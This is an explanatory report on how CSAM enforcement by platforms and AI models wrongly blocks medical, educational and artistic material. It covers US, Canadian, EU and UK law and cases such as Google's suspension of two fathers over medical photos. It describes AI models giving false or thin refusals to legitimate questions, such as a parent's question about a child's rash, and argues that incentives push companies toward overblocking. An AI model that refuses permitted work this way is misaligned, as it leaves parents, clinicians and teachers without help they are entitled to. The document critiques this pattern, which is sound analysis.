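# Protecting medical, educational and artistic uses near child-safety boundaries in content policy

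## What is prohibited, and why does legitimate material get caught?

Online platforms and AI companies ban sexual content involving minors and allow no exceptions. In enforcing the ban, they also block some material that is not sexual, such as medical questions, sex education, works of art, news reports and survivors' accounts of abuse. Policy writers and enforcers therefore have to distinguish prohibited material from material that only shares its vocabulary or subject.

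A parent's question to a chatbot about a rash on a toddler's genitals can contain the same words as prohibited text. It gives a small child's age, names a sexual organ and describes how the skin looks and where it hurts. But the parent wants the child to stop hurting, and a good answer covers the usual causes of nappy rash, how to clean and protect the skin, and which signs call for a doctor. Nothing in the exchange treats the child as an object of sexual interest, which a system that reacts only to vocabulary will miss. The trade publication MediaPost describes filters that look for particular keywords or body parts regardless of the query's context.

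### The core prohibition

The core rule bans producing, sharing or helping anyone obtain sexual content involving minors, with no exception for purpose or fiction. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines minors as anyone under 18 in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) and applies its ban whether or not AI generated any part of the material. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, extends its rule to non-real depictions with a human likeness, including art, AI-generated content, fictional characters and dolls.

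Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is now the preferred term for what statutes and newspapers long called "child pornography". ECPAT's *Overview Terminology Guidelines 2025* (2025) explains that "pornography" mainly refers to material that shows consenting adults and is often legal, while a sexualised depiction of a child is itself a form of abuse. US federal law still uses the older term.

Legitimate material is medical, educational, artistic, journalistic or testimonial content that mentions or shows children's bodies, sexuality or abuse without sexualising a child. Statutes make exceptions for some of it, but most of it, such as a parent's question about a child's rash, needs no exception because the core prohibition doesn't cover it.

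Companies complicate this by adding broader rules to the core one. Meta, for example, bans child nudity as a separate category, whether the depiction is real or not. A photograph of a naked toddler can break a nudity rule without being sexual, so the rules catch some legitimate material even when moderators apply them exactly as written.

The case for an absolute ban starts with harm to real children. Photographs and films of abuse record crimes against the child in them, and every further copy exposes that child again, often long after the abuse has ended. Child-protection organisations call this revictimisation. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, receives reports of such material through its CyberTipline. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes images of a single child that have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times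 in submissions. Many of the files that companies reported in 2025 were copies; 48% of the images and 28% of the videos were unique.

AI-generated material can have real victims, although some people argue that it differs because no child was present when it was made. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) reports that offenders use AI to make sexual images of children who had not previously been abused, to produce new images of known survivors, and to groom, coerce and extort. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM since 2023.

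Criminal law leaves companies little discretion over CSAM. Knowingly possessing or distributing it is already a serious federal crime in the United States, as Mullin (2026) points out in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

Arguing exceptions case by case is also risky in practice, because anyone can claim to be a doctor, a novelist or a researcher, and neither a moderator nor a chatbot can usually check. OpenAI reports that some users have presented prohibited requests as fiction. If a stated purpose could unlock prohibited content, anyone could get around the ban by stating one. An absolute rule makes the claimed purpose irrelevant once the content is sexual and involves a minor. But a person or system still has to decide whether the content is sexual, and legitimate material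 gets caught at this step.

### Where enforcement happens

Companies enforce the ban mainly by comparing files with known abuse images, scoring new images and text, and restricting which requests language models answer.

Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with those of known abuse images. Jasper (2022) wrote in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* that about 90% of the imagery Google reported matched previously identified material. NCMEC's analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to a list, and by the end of 2025 NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. A match doesn't show who sent the file or why. That seldom matters for a file on a well-checked list, and a parent's new photograph of a rash won't be on any list. However, matching systems also catch files that closely resemble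 a listed one without being identical, so an engineer has to decide how similar a file must be to count as a match.

Amazon's experience in 2025 shows how much can depend on that decision. The company scanned public web data for known CSAM before training AI models on it, then removed and reported 1,098,047 images and videos. Amazon says in its transparency report that human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them, about one in 250, and that it retracted the other 1,093,671 reports. Amazon (2026) gave the same figures in a letter to Senate Judiciary Committee Chair Chuck Grassley. A spokesperson said the company had chosen an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything (The Star, *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material*, 2026).

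The 99.6% error rate applies to the items the tool flagged, not to everything it scanned. Amazon scanned billions of items. If that means at least two billion, the tool wrongly flagged fewer than one item in 1,800. Confirmed CSAM was far rarer, at most about one item in 457,000, so even a small rate of error produced many more wrong flags than right ones. The same arithmetic applies to any system that searches a huge and mostly innocent collection for something rare. Jasper describes Google's false positive rate as "extremely low", which may well be true, but an account holder can't work out from that rate alone how often a flag is mistaken. That also depends on how rare the prohibited material is and what human reviewers do before anyone acts.

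Amazon wrongly flagged files in web data, not in customers' accounts, and neither Amazon document describes what the files showed. The episode is good evidence about thresholds, but it doesn't show how often medical or artistic images get caught.

For material that is not on any list, companies use a classifier, a model that scores how likely new content is to break a rule. OpenAI runs one from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, on images that users upload. Google's classifiers detect patterns found in confirmed CSAM. Jasper writes that they classify an image of a child in a bathtub as benign and that specialists check each newly flagged image before Google reports it, though parents have lost accounts over photographs taken for a doctor. A classifier cannot determine from the file alone that the recipient was a paediatrician. Engineers can provide some of this context by including the surrounding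 messages, and OpenAI says that it uses "context-aware classifiers" alongside human reviewers, who see content only after a classifier has flagged it.

The language model makes the last of these decisions, because companies train their models to decline prohibited requests. It usually has the most context. In the rash example, it has the whole conversation, including any mention of nappies, creams or a doctor's appointment. It cannot confirm that the user is a parent, but that hardly matters for this question because advice on cleaning and protecting a toddler's skin is harmless whoever reads it.

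These decisions can go wrong in different ways:

- A **wrongful flag** occurs when a detection system or reviewer marks legitimate material as a child-safety violation.
- A **false refusal** occurs when an AI model declines a legitimate request, or answers it so thinly that the answer is useless. A reply to the parent that consists only of a suggestion to see a professional would count.
- A **miss** is prohibited content that a system fails to stop.

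Lowering the score at which a given classifier flags material means it misses less prohibited material but wrongly flags more legitimate material. A better classifier can reduce both errors, but choosing a threshold still requires judging which error is worse, and most of the pressure on companies is to avoid misses.

### Why companies lean towards blocking

US law requires online providers to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC. The duty, which the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* sets out at section 2258A of Title 18, begins when a provider has "actual knowledge" of facts that point to an apparent violation. The provider must then report as soon as reasonably possible, and it must preserve the contents of the report for a year. One that knowingly and willfully fails to report faces these maximum fines:

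| Provider's monthly active users | First failure | Later failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million or more | $850,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Fewer than 100 million | $600,000 | $850,000 |

Before May 2024, the maximum fines were $150,000 for a first failure and $300,000 for later ones. Congress raised them in the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), which also extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code list one later change, in December 2025, which affects the data that NCMEC passes to law enforcement but not the fines.

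Mistakenly reporting an image carries much less legal risk than failing to report one, which can lead to a fine. Under *18 U.S.C. § 2258B*, nobody may sue or prosecute a provider over its reporting unless it engaged in intentional misconduct or acted with malice or recklessness. A company lawyer who is unsure about an image therefore has a legal reason to favour reporting it.

Still, the statute requires less than companies sometimes do in its name. It does not require them to monitor users or scan for CSAM, and it does not fine a provider for failing to report a file it never learned of, because the penalty covers only knowing failures. It also does not require a chatbot to refuse a question about a rash, which describes no offence. The law can explain why a company reports a borderline photograph, but false refusals of medical questions result instead from how the company builds its model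 and what it fears.

Platforms fear publicly failing to block prohibited material. On 23 November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX and affiliated companies over Grok, their AI chatbot. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports Oregon's allegation that the companies misled consumers about safeguards while Grok generated and distributed CSAM and other sexualised images made without consent. The company replied that its protections are designed to refuse such requests, that the users responsible had worked to get round them, and that it had promptly tightened them. No court has settled the claims, but the damage to reputation began well before the suits. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), an Associated Press report, recounts that Grok's image tools had caused a global backlash by January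 2026.

Platforms may soon face greater legal risk if they miss prohibited material. The STOP CSAM Act would let victims sue technology platforms, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office (*Hawley Negotiates Inclusion of STOP CSAM Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). On 4 December 2026, Mullin expected Congress to vote the following week on a defence bill that could include the Act.

Companies also find it unusually hard to learn how often their systems miss prohibited material. OpenAI writes that US law forbids testing AI models with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, so its staff cannot test this safeguard as thoroughly as others. A team that cannot measure its misses well has reason to refuse borderline material too. Companies rarely hear about false refusals, because a parent who is refused closes the window and asks someone else instead of reporting it.

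Companies do face some pressure to be accurate. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee announced that Grassley was opening an inquiry into eight companies, among them Meta, TikTok and Amazon, over reports too poor for investigators to use. According to the committee, NCMEC later told Grassley that all eight had significantly improved, and Amazon says that new filters have substantially cut its false positives. But this pressure concerns the quality of reports to the authorities, so it does little for someone whose question a chatbot has declined.

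### Who is affected

Parents and clinicians face the problem most directly, because caring for a child involves looking at the child's body and naming its parts. A paediatric nurse may want help with a leaflet on urinary infections, and a doctor may want help with notes on early puberty. Teachers and young people need plain language about puberty, consent and contraception, and young people may find it easier to ask a machine than an adult they know. Artists and museums hold paintings, sculptures and photographs that show unclothed children, and some of these works are centuries old.

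The same systems can flag survivors' accounts of their own childhood abuse, whether they are seeking support, giving testimony or writing a memoir. Journalists who cover abuse trials have to report the charges. Both groups are writing about abuse, so an enforcement system cannot separate their work from prohibited material by topic alone.

Child-protection workers need to discuss abuse to prevent it, and they also have to handle the reports that wrongful flags produce. False positives overwhelm investigators, who then spend their time on bogus leads, as The Washington Times (2026) noted in its coverage of Senator Grassley's inquiry. NCMEC told Grassley that none of Amazon AI Services' 2025 reports was actionable when it reached law enforcement. The volume of reports also distorted the public figures. NCMEC first counted 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025 but now puts the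 number at more than 400,000, a drop about the size of Amazon's retraction.

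## How does the law separate medical, educational and artistic material from abuse material?

Courts and legislatures had to separate legitimate material from CSAM long before platforms did, and they have relied on two designs, which most countries combine. The first defines the offence narrowly. If a prosecutor must prove that an image is sexual, a dermatologist's photograph of a child's rash falls outside the offence, and the dermatologist has nothing to justify. The second defines the offence broadly and adds a defence for people with a good reason, such as medicine or research. The dermatologist should go free under either design, but under the second may first have to explain the photograph to the police, and perhaps to a court.

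### The United States: *Ferber* and the narrow definition

The leading U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *New York v. Ferber* (1982). New York had banned the distribution of material that showed a child under 16 in a sexual performance, whether or not it was legally obscene. Paul Ferber, who owned a Manhattan bookshop, sold two such films to an undercover officer, and a jury convicted him. New York's highest court reversed the conviction, partly because it thought the law would also ban medical and educational books that dealt with adolescent sex realistically.

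All nine justices voted to overturn that ruling, though for different reasons. The majority argued that circulating a film of abuse adds to the child's harm, and that sales give people a reason to make more. The Court therefore refused to limit the ban to obscene works. Under the Justice Department's description of the obscenity test, a work is obscene if it appeals to a prurient (shameful or morbid) interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value when taken as a whole. A film can have serious value and still harm the child whose abuse it records.

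The majority acknowledged the worry that the law could cover protected works, "ranging from medical textbooks to pictorials in the National Geographic", but doubted that these made up more than a "tiny fraction" of the material it covered. It thought courts could deal with them case by case.

The justices disagreed about how courts should handle such a case. Justice O'Connor thought the Constitution might let a state ban explicit depictions of minors whatever their social value, because the child suffers the same harm whether viewers find a photograph edifying or tasteless. She added that clinical pictures in a medical textbook might not involve exploitation. Justice Brennan would have protected any depiction with serious literary, artistic, scientific or medical value. Justice Stevens wanted courts to consider context as well as content, so that showing a film to a legislative committee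 or research scientists could be lawful even if selling it was a crime.

O'Connor's reasoning fits an absolute prohibition best. It would protect the clinical picture because nobody exploited a child to make it, but it would not protect a recording of real abuse just because an artist or a scientist wants to use it. Brennan's and Stevens's approaches require judging a work's merit or its audience's motives, which a filter can't do, though a court can try.

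*Ferber* also limited the offence. The law must list the sexual conduct it covers, the material must depict that conduct visually, and the defendant must have some knowledge of what the material is. Written descriptions keep their constitutional protection unless they are obscene. The Court repeated an earlier holding that nudity "without more" is protected expression. Because of these limits, most medical and educational material in the United States is lawful without a special exception.

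### The "lascivious exhibition" standard

Federal law defines child pornography as a visual depiction of a minor engaging in "sexually explicit conduct". The term covers sexual acts, which are fairly easy to recognise, and the "lascivious exhibition" of a child's genital, anal or pubic area, which is harder to recognise. Courts have to apply that phrase to images that treat a child sexually without showing an act, but not to bath photographs or medical records.

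In *United States v. Dost* (1986), a federal court in California listed six factors to weigh: the focus of the picture, its setting, the child's pose, the child's clothing, any suggestion of sexual willingness, and whether the picture seems designed to elicit a sexual response. No single factor is decisive. A doctor's photograph of a rash, for example, may centre on a child's genitals without being sexual. NYU Law's *Amy Adler discusses her legal scholarship in interdisciplinary forum* recounts *United States v. Knox* (1994), in which a federal appeals court held that even a picture of a fully clothed child can qualify as abuse material.

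Most federal courts use the Dost factors, but *The "Dost Test" in Child Pornography Law* (Adler, 2016) argues that the decisions applying them are fundamentally uncertain and that many may be unconstitutional. Adler also objects, as NYU Law reports, that the test teaches adults to examine pictures of children as a paedophile would. This is a practical problem as well as a moral one, because a reviewer who searches an ordinary family photograph for sexual meaning is more likely to find some.

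The factor about eliciting a sexual response is especially ambiguous because it could refer to the photographer's intention, to what an ordinary viewer sees in the picture, or to the reaction of a particular collector of such pictures. Under the last reading, an innocent photograph could become unlawful because of who looked at it.

Some judges would rather go back to the statute. Higginbotham (2011), in *United States v. Steen*, warned that the factors pull courts away from the statute's language and said that lay people can understand "lascivious" without them. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., went further in *United States v. Charles Hillie* (2022), where the panel rejected the factors as a definition and held that the display must connote sexual desire or an inclination towards sexual activity. Judges elsewhere have kept the factors. The Eighth Circuit applied them in *United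 States v. William Dahl* in 2025, a year after the full court had declined to abandon them. Its longer list includes the captions on pictures, so its judges can use evidence from outside the image itself.

This disagreement matters more for art and ambiguous family pictures than for ordinary medical photographs, which should pass under either approach. Federal judges disagree even with full trial records, so a company can't expect its reviewers to agree just because it copied the legal definition into its policy.

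### Film, literature and computer-made images

Congress widened the federal ban in 1996 to cover any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, including images made with young-looking adults or with computers. The U.S. Supreme Court struck that provision down as too broad in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Education Week (2002) reported that Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, named *American Beauty*, *Traffic* and a 1996 version of *Romeo and Juliet* as films that explored themes within the ban's reach. A single explicit scene could have exposed anyone who owned such a film to severe punishment, without any court having to consider the rest of the film.

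The two rulings are consistent because *Ferber* rested on the abuse of real children, and the 1996 provision also covered images made without using a child. The University of Virginia's *Free Speech* reproduces a passage from the 2002 opinion stating the wider principle that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech, and that lawful speech does not lose protection because it resembles unlawful speech. Wrongly flagging lawful material because it resembles abuse material is the same kind of mistake. But the First Amendment restrains the government and gives users no similar right against a private company's moderation rules.

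Congress responded in 2003 with a law based on obscenity. The U.S. Code's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children* covers visual depictions of any kind, including drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. A prosecutor must prove either that a work depicts a minor in sexually explicit conduct and is obscene, or that it depicts an apparent minor in one of a shorter list of graphic acts and "lacks serious literary, artistic, political, or scientific value". The prosecutor has to prove the lack of value because it is part of the offence. Congress thus gave art more room here than in the law on images of real children, which has no general exception for artistic value.

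Prosecutors now use the 2003 law against AI-generated images. The Justice Department (2026) announced that a federal jury in Springfield convicted a man in June 2026 of using AI to produce obscene images and of receiving child pornography that showed real children.

In *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing AI-generated images, and with sending such material to a minor. On 25 August the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of only the possession charge, and the other charges remain. The court considered itself bound by *Free Speech Coalition* and by *Stanley v. Georgia*, a 1969 ruling that protects the possession of obscene material at home. The government had conceded that the images neither showed an actual child nor could be linked to one, and the Supreme Court has long allowed states to punish possession of images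 of real children, even at home.

The ruling concerns privacy in the home, so it doesn't help medical or artistic uses or give companies a reason to relax their rules. Mealey's' *7th Circuit* (2026) reports that the judges had "some concerns" about lines the Supreme Court drew before current image generators existed, and that one judge wrote separately that courts would benefit from new guidance. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also calls on the Supreme Court to clarify the law. Members of Congress introduced the ENFORCE Act, a bill on AI-generated CSAM, in the House in August 2025 and in the Senate that October, according to Thorn's *The ENFORCE Act*.

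### Canada: a defence with two conditions

Canada's Criminal Code defines abuse material more broadly than US federal law does. It covers some written material and audio recordings, as well as images of people depicted as under 18, whether or not those people exist, so it already applies to much AI-generated material. Since October 2025 the Code has called this material "child sexual abuse and exploitation material" instead of "child pornography".

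The Code still narrows the offence for images that show no sexual activity. The prosecutor must prove that the dominant characteristic of such an image is the depiction, "for a sexual purpose", of a child's sexual organs or anal region. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada held that judges should decide this as a reasonable viewer would, objectively and in context. Ordinary family photographs of naked children generally fall outside the definition, but the Court noted that someone could change a photograph's meaning by putting it in an album of sexual pictures and adding a sexual caption.

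In *Sharpe*, the court upheld the ban on possession, apart from two narrow exceptions for private material. It also interpreted the Code's then-existing defence of "artistic merit" broadly, so that any objectively established artistic value, however small, was enough. At the new trial in 2002, the judge heard literary experts on the merit of John Robin Sharpe's stories and acquitted him on the charges about them, but convicted him on the charges about photographs.

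Parliament replaced that defence in 2005. A defendant now needs a legitimate purpose related to the administration of justice, science, medicine, education or art, and the act must not pose an undue risk of harm to people under 18. A doctor who keeps clinical photographs in a secure file for a colleague's opinion would meet both conditions. If the same doctor posted the photographs publicly with the child's face visible, the risk to the child could defeat the defence even if the medical purpose was genuine.

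In *R v Katigbak* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada explained how judges should test a claimed purpose. The defendant must have acted in good faith for one of the listed purposes, and a reasonable person must be able to see a real connection between the act and that purpose. Only physical or psychological harm counts as harm under the test, so moral disapproval is not enough. Once the evidence raises the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The test gives real protection to doctors and teachers, but merely claiming to be an artist does little to support the defence.

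### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse uses both designs. Material that visually depicts a child in sexually explicit conduct falls within its definition whatever the purpose. A depiction of a child's sexual organs falls within it only if it is "for primarily sexual purposes", so a paediatric atlas needs no defence. For material inside the definition, the directive requires member states to punish only conduct "without right". According to its preamble, this phrase allows them to provide a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes. They need not provide one, so a researcher's position can differ from one country to the next.

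The European Commission proposed a revised directive in February 2024, partly to deal with AI-generated material. National governments agreed their position that December. The European Parliament adopted its own in June 2025, and also wanted to criminalise AI systems designed or adapted primarily for child sexual abuse. The two sides then began negotiating a final text.

In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 bans "indecent" photographs and pseudo-photographs of children. Pseudo-photographs are computer-made images that look like photographs. The law there has no "primarily sexual purposes" test for photographs, and jurors judge indecency by recognised standards of propriety. In *R v Graham-Kerr* (1988), the Court of Appeal held that the photographer's motive, innocent or not, is irrelevant to that decision.

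Purpose becomes relevant later, when people charged with possessing or sharing an indecent photograph can try to prove in their defence that they had a "legitimate reason". In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), which concerned a university lecturer who claimed to be doing research, the High Court said that courts should approach such claims with some scepticism and ask whether the defendant was a genuine researcher with no alternative to holding the material. The defence does not cover taking the photograph, so a clinician who photographs a child's injury depends mainly on the picture not being indecent.

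A 2009 law on drawings and other non-photographic images is closer to the EU's wording. It covers an image only if, among other things, the image is pornographic, meaning that it appears to have been produced "solely or principally for the purpose of sexual arousal". The Crime and Policing Bill, which the UK government introduced in February 2025, proposed an offence aimed at AI models that people make or adapt to generate CSAM. Ministers later proposed letting authorised organisations test models for this risk, and Stanford researchers have urged the US Congress to create a comparable safe harbour, as Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports.

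### Why legal exceptions do not transfer directly to platforms

A court deciding why somebody made or kept an image can hear from that person, from expert witnesses and from investigators who have read the surrounding messages. The judge in *Sharpe* heard literary experts, and the lecturer in *Atkins* had to defend the claim of research under questioning. An automated classifier has the file and, at best, some nearby messages. It would have to infer purpose from these even if engineers copied the words "for primarily sexual purposes" into its instructions.

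*Ferber*'s reassurance that protected works would be only a "tiny fraction" of the material covered by New York's law also does not apply to platforms. A platform scans a much larger and mostly innocent collection, where wrongful flags can far outnumber correct ones, as they did in Amazon's 2025 scan. The Court also assumed that judges would correct occasional errors case by case, but a company that suspends accounts automatically may not examine a case until the user appeals.

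The standards of proof differ too. A criminal court convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a US provider must report an "apparent" violation. The lower standard is reasonable for a report, which should only start an inquiry, but it becomes harmful when a company treats its own suspicion as a finding of guilt. Even a sound legal exception can come too late to prevent a seizure. In Fort Worth in 2025, police seized Sally Mann's photographs from a museum, and a grand jury later declined to bring charges.

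Much of what chatbots produce is text, but US child pornography law concerns images, so it offers little guidance on a written answer about puberty or a survivor's memoir. Canadian law covers some writing, but the defence it allows depends on the writer's purpose, which a chatbot usually cannot check.

The narrow definition is therefore the better model for most decisions a machine has to make. A chatbot can check whether its answer would sexualise a child without knowing who is asking. A lesson plan on consent doesn't sexualise children, so it is safe to give to a stranger.

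Whether some material is allowed depends on its holder's role, as with forensic photographs that a hospital sends to a court. A platform needs an escalation-only exception for this material, meaning that specialist staff may apply it but front-line reviewers and automated systems may not. Before deciding, the specialists can ask the hospital for documents, call the doctor back and check who will receive the photographs.

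## What happens when a system mistakes family or medical photographs for abuse?

In February 2021, Google disabled the accounts of two fathers who had photographed their young sons' infections for a doctor. Police investigated and cleared both men, but Google refused to restore the accounts. The New York Times reported both cases in *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022), identifying the men only by their first names, Mark and Cassio.

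### The fathers in San Francisco and Houston

Mark, who lived in San Francisco, noticed on a Friday night that his son's genitals were swollen and sore. He photographed them on his Android phone to track the problem. His wife called an advice nurse, who asked for pictures for a doctor to look at before a video appointment the next morning. She texted some of Mark's photographs to her own phone and uploaded them to the healthcare provider's messaging system. The doctor used them to diagnose the problem and prescribed antibiotics, which quickly cleared it up.

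Mark's phone also backed up its photographs to Google automatically. Google told the newspaper that it scans files only after a user takes an "affirmative action", but it counts automatic backup as one. Google's classifier flagged the pictures. Normally, a human moderator then checks flagged images against the federal definition of CSAM, and Google locks the account, searches it for more material and reports the user to NCMEC.

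Google disabled Mark's account two days after he took the photographs. Its notice referred to "harmful content" that might be illegal and linked to a list of possible reasons that included child sexual abuse. He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs, including the record of his son's first years. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his phone company. Other websites sent their security codes to that number or to his Gmail address, so he couldn't log in to many of them.

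Mark had once worked as an engineer on a large company's tool for taking down videos that users had flagged. He knew such systems often include a human check, so he expected a person to correct the mistake. He filed an appeal explaining the infection, but Google rejected it a few days later without giving a reason.

The San Francisco police were already investigating, and within a week of the photographs they had used a warrant to obtain Mark's searches, location history, messages and files. Mark learned of the investigation only in December, when he received a letter. The investigator, Nicholas Hillard, had concluded that "no crime occurred" and closed the case. Hillard had tried to contact Mark earlier, but the phone number and email address didn't work.

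Mark appealed again and enclosed the police report. Google refused again, and later told him it was deleting the account permanently. He asked a lawyer about suing and decided it probably wasn't worth $7,000.

Cassio's case began in Houston a day after Mark's. A paediatrician asked him for photographs of his son's infection, his Android phone backed them up, and he sent them to his wife through Google's chat service. Google disabled his account while he was buying a house. When he asked his mortgage broker to use a different email address, the broker became suspicious, and his estate agent had to vouch for him. A Houston detective called him in that autumn and quickly cleared him after seeing his messages with the paediatrician. Like Mark, he didn't get his account back. A customer support representative told him that sending the pictures to his wife had broken the chat service's rule against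 exploiting children.

NCMEC said it alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021. According to the newspaper, that number included both boys. A wrongful flag can therefore be counted in the statistics that people use to argue that scanning works.

### Google's explanation and its safeguards

Google stood by both decisions. Claire Lilley, its head of child safety operations, said reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in Mark's photographs, and that a later search of his account had found a video from six months earlier that Google also considered problematic. Mark no longer had access to the video and didn't remember it, but from Google's description he thought he had probably filmed his wife and son in bed one morning.

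The reporter had seen Mark's photographs and thought Google's decision to flag them was understandable, but said the context mattered. Google's explanation for upholding the flag is much weaker. Mark had reported swelling, so the absence of redness is weak evidence that he wasn't worried about his son's health. Parents also photograph things that turn out to be normal, and a doctor may need the picture to confirm that they are. The police had everything Google held on Mark and found no abuse in it.

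Two months after the article appeared, Google published a fuller account of its safeguards. Jasper writes that its reviewers include people with backgrounds in law, social work and child safety, and that Google updates their training with advice from medical professionals. A member of the child safety team reviews each appeal. Google also promised to let users submit documents from independent professionals or the police.

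That promise addresses the right problem, but Mark had already sent Google a police report. Attaching a document helps only if the reviewer has instructions to give it weight.

Jasper claims an extremely low false positive rate but gives no number. In the first half of 2022, Google suspended about 270,000 accounts over CSAM. If one suspension in a thousand was a mistake, about 270 people would have wrongly lost their accounts. The true number could be lower or higher, and only Google has the records to work it out.

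The digital-rights group EFF pointed out that Google had flagged both fathers within about a day of each other. This may be a coincidence, or the software or human review may have had a fault at the time. Jon Callas, a technologist who worked at EFF, told the newspaper that there could be "tens, hundreds, thousands more" such cases, since most people accused of this wouldn't publicise it. That is a guess, but he is right that shame makes press reports an unreliable way to count cases.

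Suzanne Haney, a doctor who chaired the American Academy of Pediatrics' council on child abuse and neglect, advised parents against photographing a child's genitals even when a doctor asks. She praised Google's efforts against abuse and didn't want children to become used to such photographs. She thought most doctors probably didn't know the risk they were asking parents to take. Her advice may spare some families an investigation, but it would make remote appointments less useful for genital complaints.

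### Why a very low error rate can still produce many wrongful flags

A false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that a system flags by mistake. To see what a given rate means in practice, suppose that a company scans a billion images, that one in a million is prohibited, and that its classifier detects 90% of the prohibited ones. The collection contains 1,000 prohibited images, so the classifier correctly flags 900 and misses 100. The number of wrongful flags depends on the false positive rate:

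| False positive rate | Wrongful flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | about 1,000,000 | 900 | about 0.09% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10,000 | 900 | about 8% |
| 1 in a million | about 1,000 | 900 | about 47% |
| 1 in 10 million | about 100 | 900 | about 90% |

As in Amazon's 2025 scan, wrongful flags can outnumber correct ones even when the false positive rate is very low. Even at a rate of one in a million, slightly more than half of the flags are wrong. If prohibited images were more common, at one in 10,000, a classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate would produce 90,000 correct flags and a million wrongful ones in a scan of a billion images, so about 8% of its flags would be correct.

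Human review reduces these numbers but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose reviewers wrongly confirm one in a hundred legitimate images. With a million wrongful flags, they would confirm 10,000, still far more than the 900 correct ones. With 1,000 wrongful flags, they would confirm about ten. A company therefore needs an accurate classifier as well as careful reviewers.

The calculation assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to misjudge any legitimate image, which is too optimistic for medical photographs. Anyone can see that a chessboard is harmless, but a close-up of a child's infection may look suspicious to the reviewer for the same reason that the classifier flagged it. Human review is therefore least useful for families with medical photographs, who need it most.

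### What the official figures measure

A temporary EU law from 2021 exempts messaging services from certain privacy rules so that they can scan for CSAM voluntarily, and it requires them to publish yearly reports that include their errors. In figures cited by EFF, LinkedIn reported that it matched files from 75 accounts to known CSAM in the second half of 2021, and that manual review confirmed 31 of the cases, or 41%.

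As with Amazon's figures, the other 59% is a share of what the system flagged, not of everything it scanned, and 75 accounts is a small sample. But LinkedIn was looking for known images, which is supposed to be the most reliable kind of detection, so the result is a good reason to have people check matches too.

German police measure errors at a later stage, after companies have sent their reports to NCMEC and NCMEC has passed them on. The Federal Criminal Police Office received about 205,700 such reports in 2024 and judged about 99,400 of them, or 48%, not criminally relevant under German law. This is a share of reports, so it can't be compared directly with a false positive rate either. It also covers more than mistaken images, because a US company may have to report material that is legal in Germany, so it doesn't show how many suspects had taken innocent family or medical photographs.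 Still, police spent time on nearly 100,000 reports in one year that described no offence.

EFF also cites a Facebook study of 150 accounts that the company had reported, in which 75% of users had shared the images for "non-malicious" reasons such as outrage or poor humour. The study examined why people shared the images, so it does not support EFF's claim that scans are inaccurate. A scan that flags CSAM is correct even if the user forwarded it in outrage.

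Claims about accuracy can be just as misleading. In August 2022 Ylva Johansson, then the EU's home affairs commissioner, wrote that tools for detecting grooming would be 88% accurate before human review. If that means 88% of flags are correct, 12 in every 100 flagged conversations are innocent. If it means the tool classifies 88% of all messages correctly, it could make 120 million mistakes in every billion messages. EFF's reply added to the confusion by treating an accuracy rate above 90% as a false positive rate.

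The European Commission reviewed the temporary law in 2023 and concluded that the companies' data were insufficient to settle whether the scanning was proportionate. In November 2025, national governments agreed their position on a permanent law, under which scanning would stay voluntary. The next month, the Commission proposed extending the temporary law, which was due to expire on 3 April 2026, by two years. The argument was still going on in July 2026, when donn's post on the discussion site Tildes, *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, cited a "renewed push" for scanning legislation as a reason to worry about the bans.

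### Discord's bans over harmless images

Discord, a chat service with more than 200 million monthly users, admitted in July 2026 that it had wrongly banned people for posting harmless images. According to the company's statement, which donn copied into a post, it wrongly banned about 8,200 accounts between May and the previous week, and 200 more over the weekend.

Discord acknowledged that matching uploads against known harmful material can produce false positives, and said that staff therefore review flagged content before the company takes action. The software is supposed to pause the user's uploads during the review. A bug made it ban the account instead, and then stopped it from lifting the ban when staff cleared the account.

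Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* describes it as hard to imagine that a reviewer would decide a screenshot of a Minecraft inventory deserved a ban. Discord said its reviewers had correctly decided against bans, but the users stayed banned anyway.

Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's chief technology officer, attributed only about 200 mistaken bans to grid-like images, according to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*. About 8,000 others involved what he called "other benign images". News reports concentrated on chessboards, Minecraft inventories and other images with square grids, but a special rule for grids would have prevented only about 2% of the bans.

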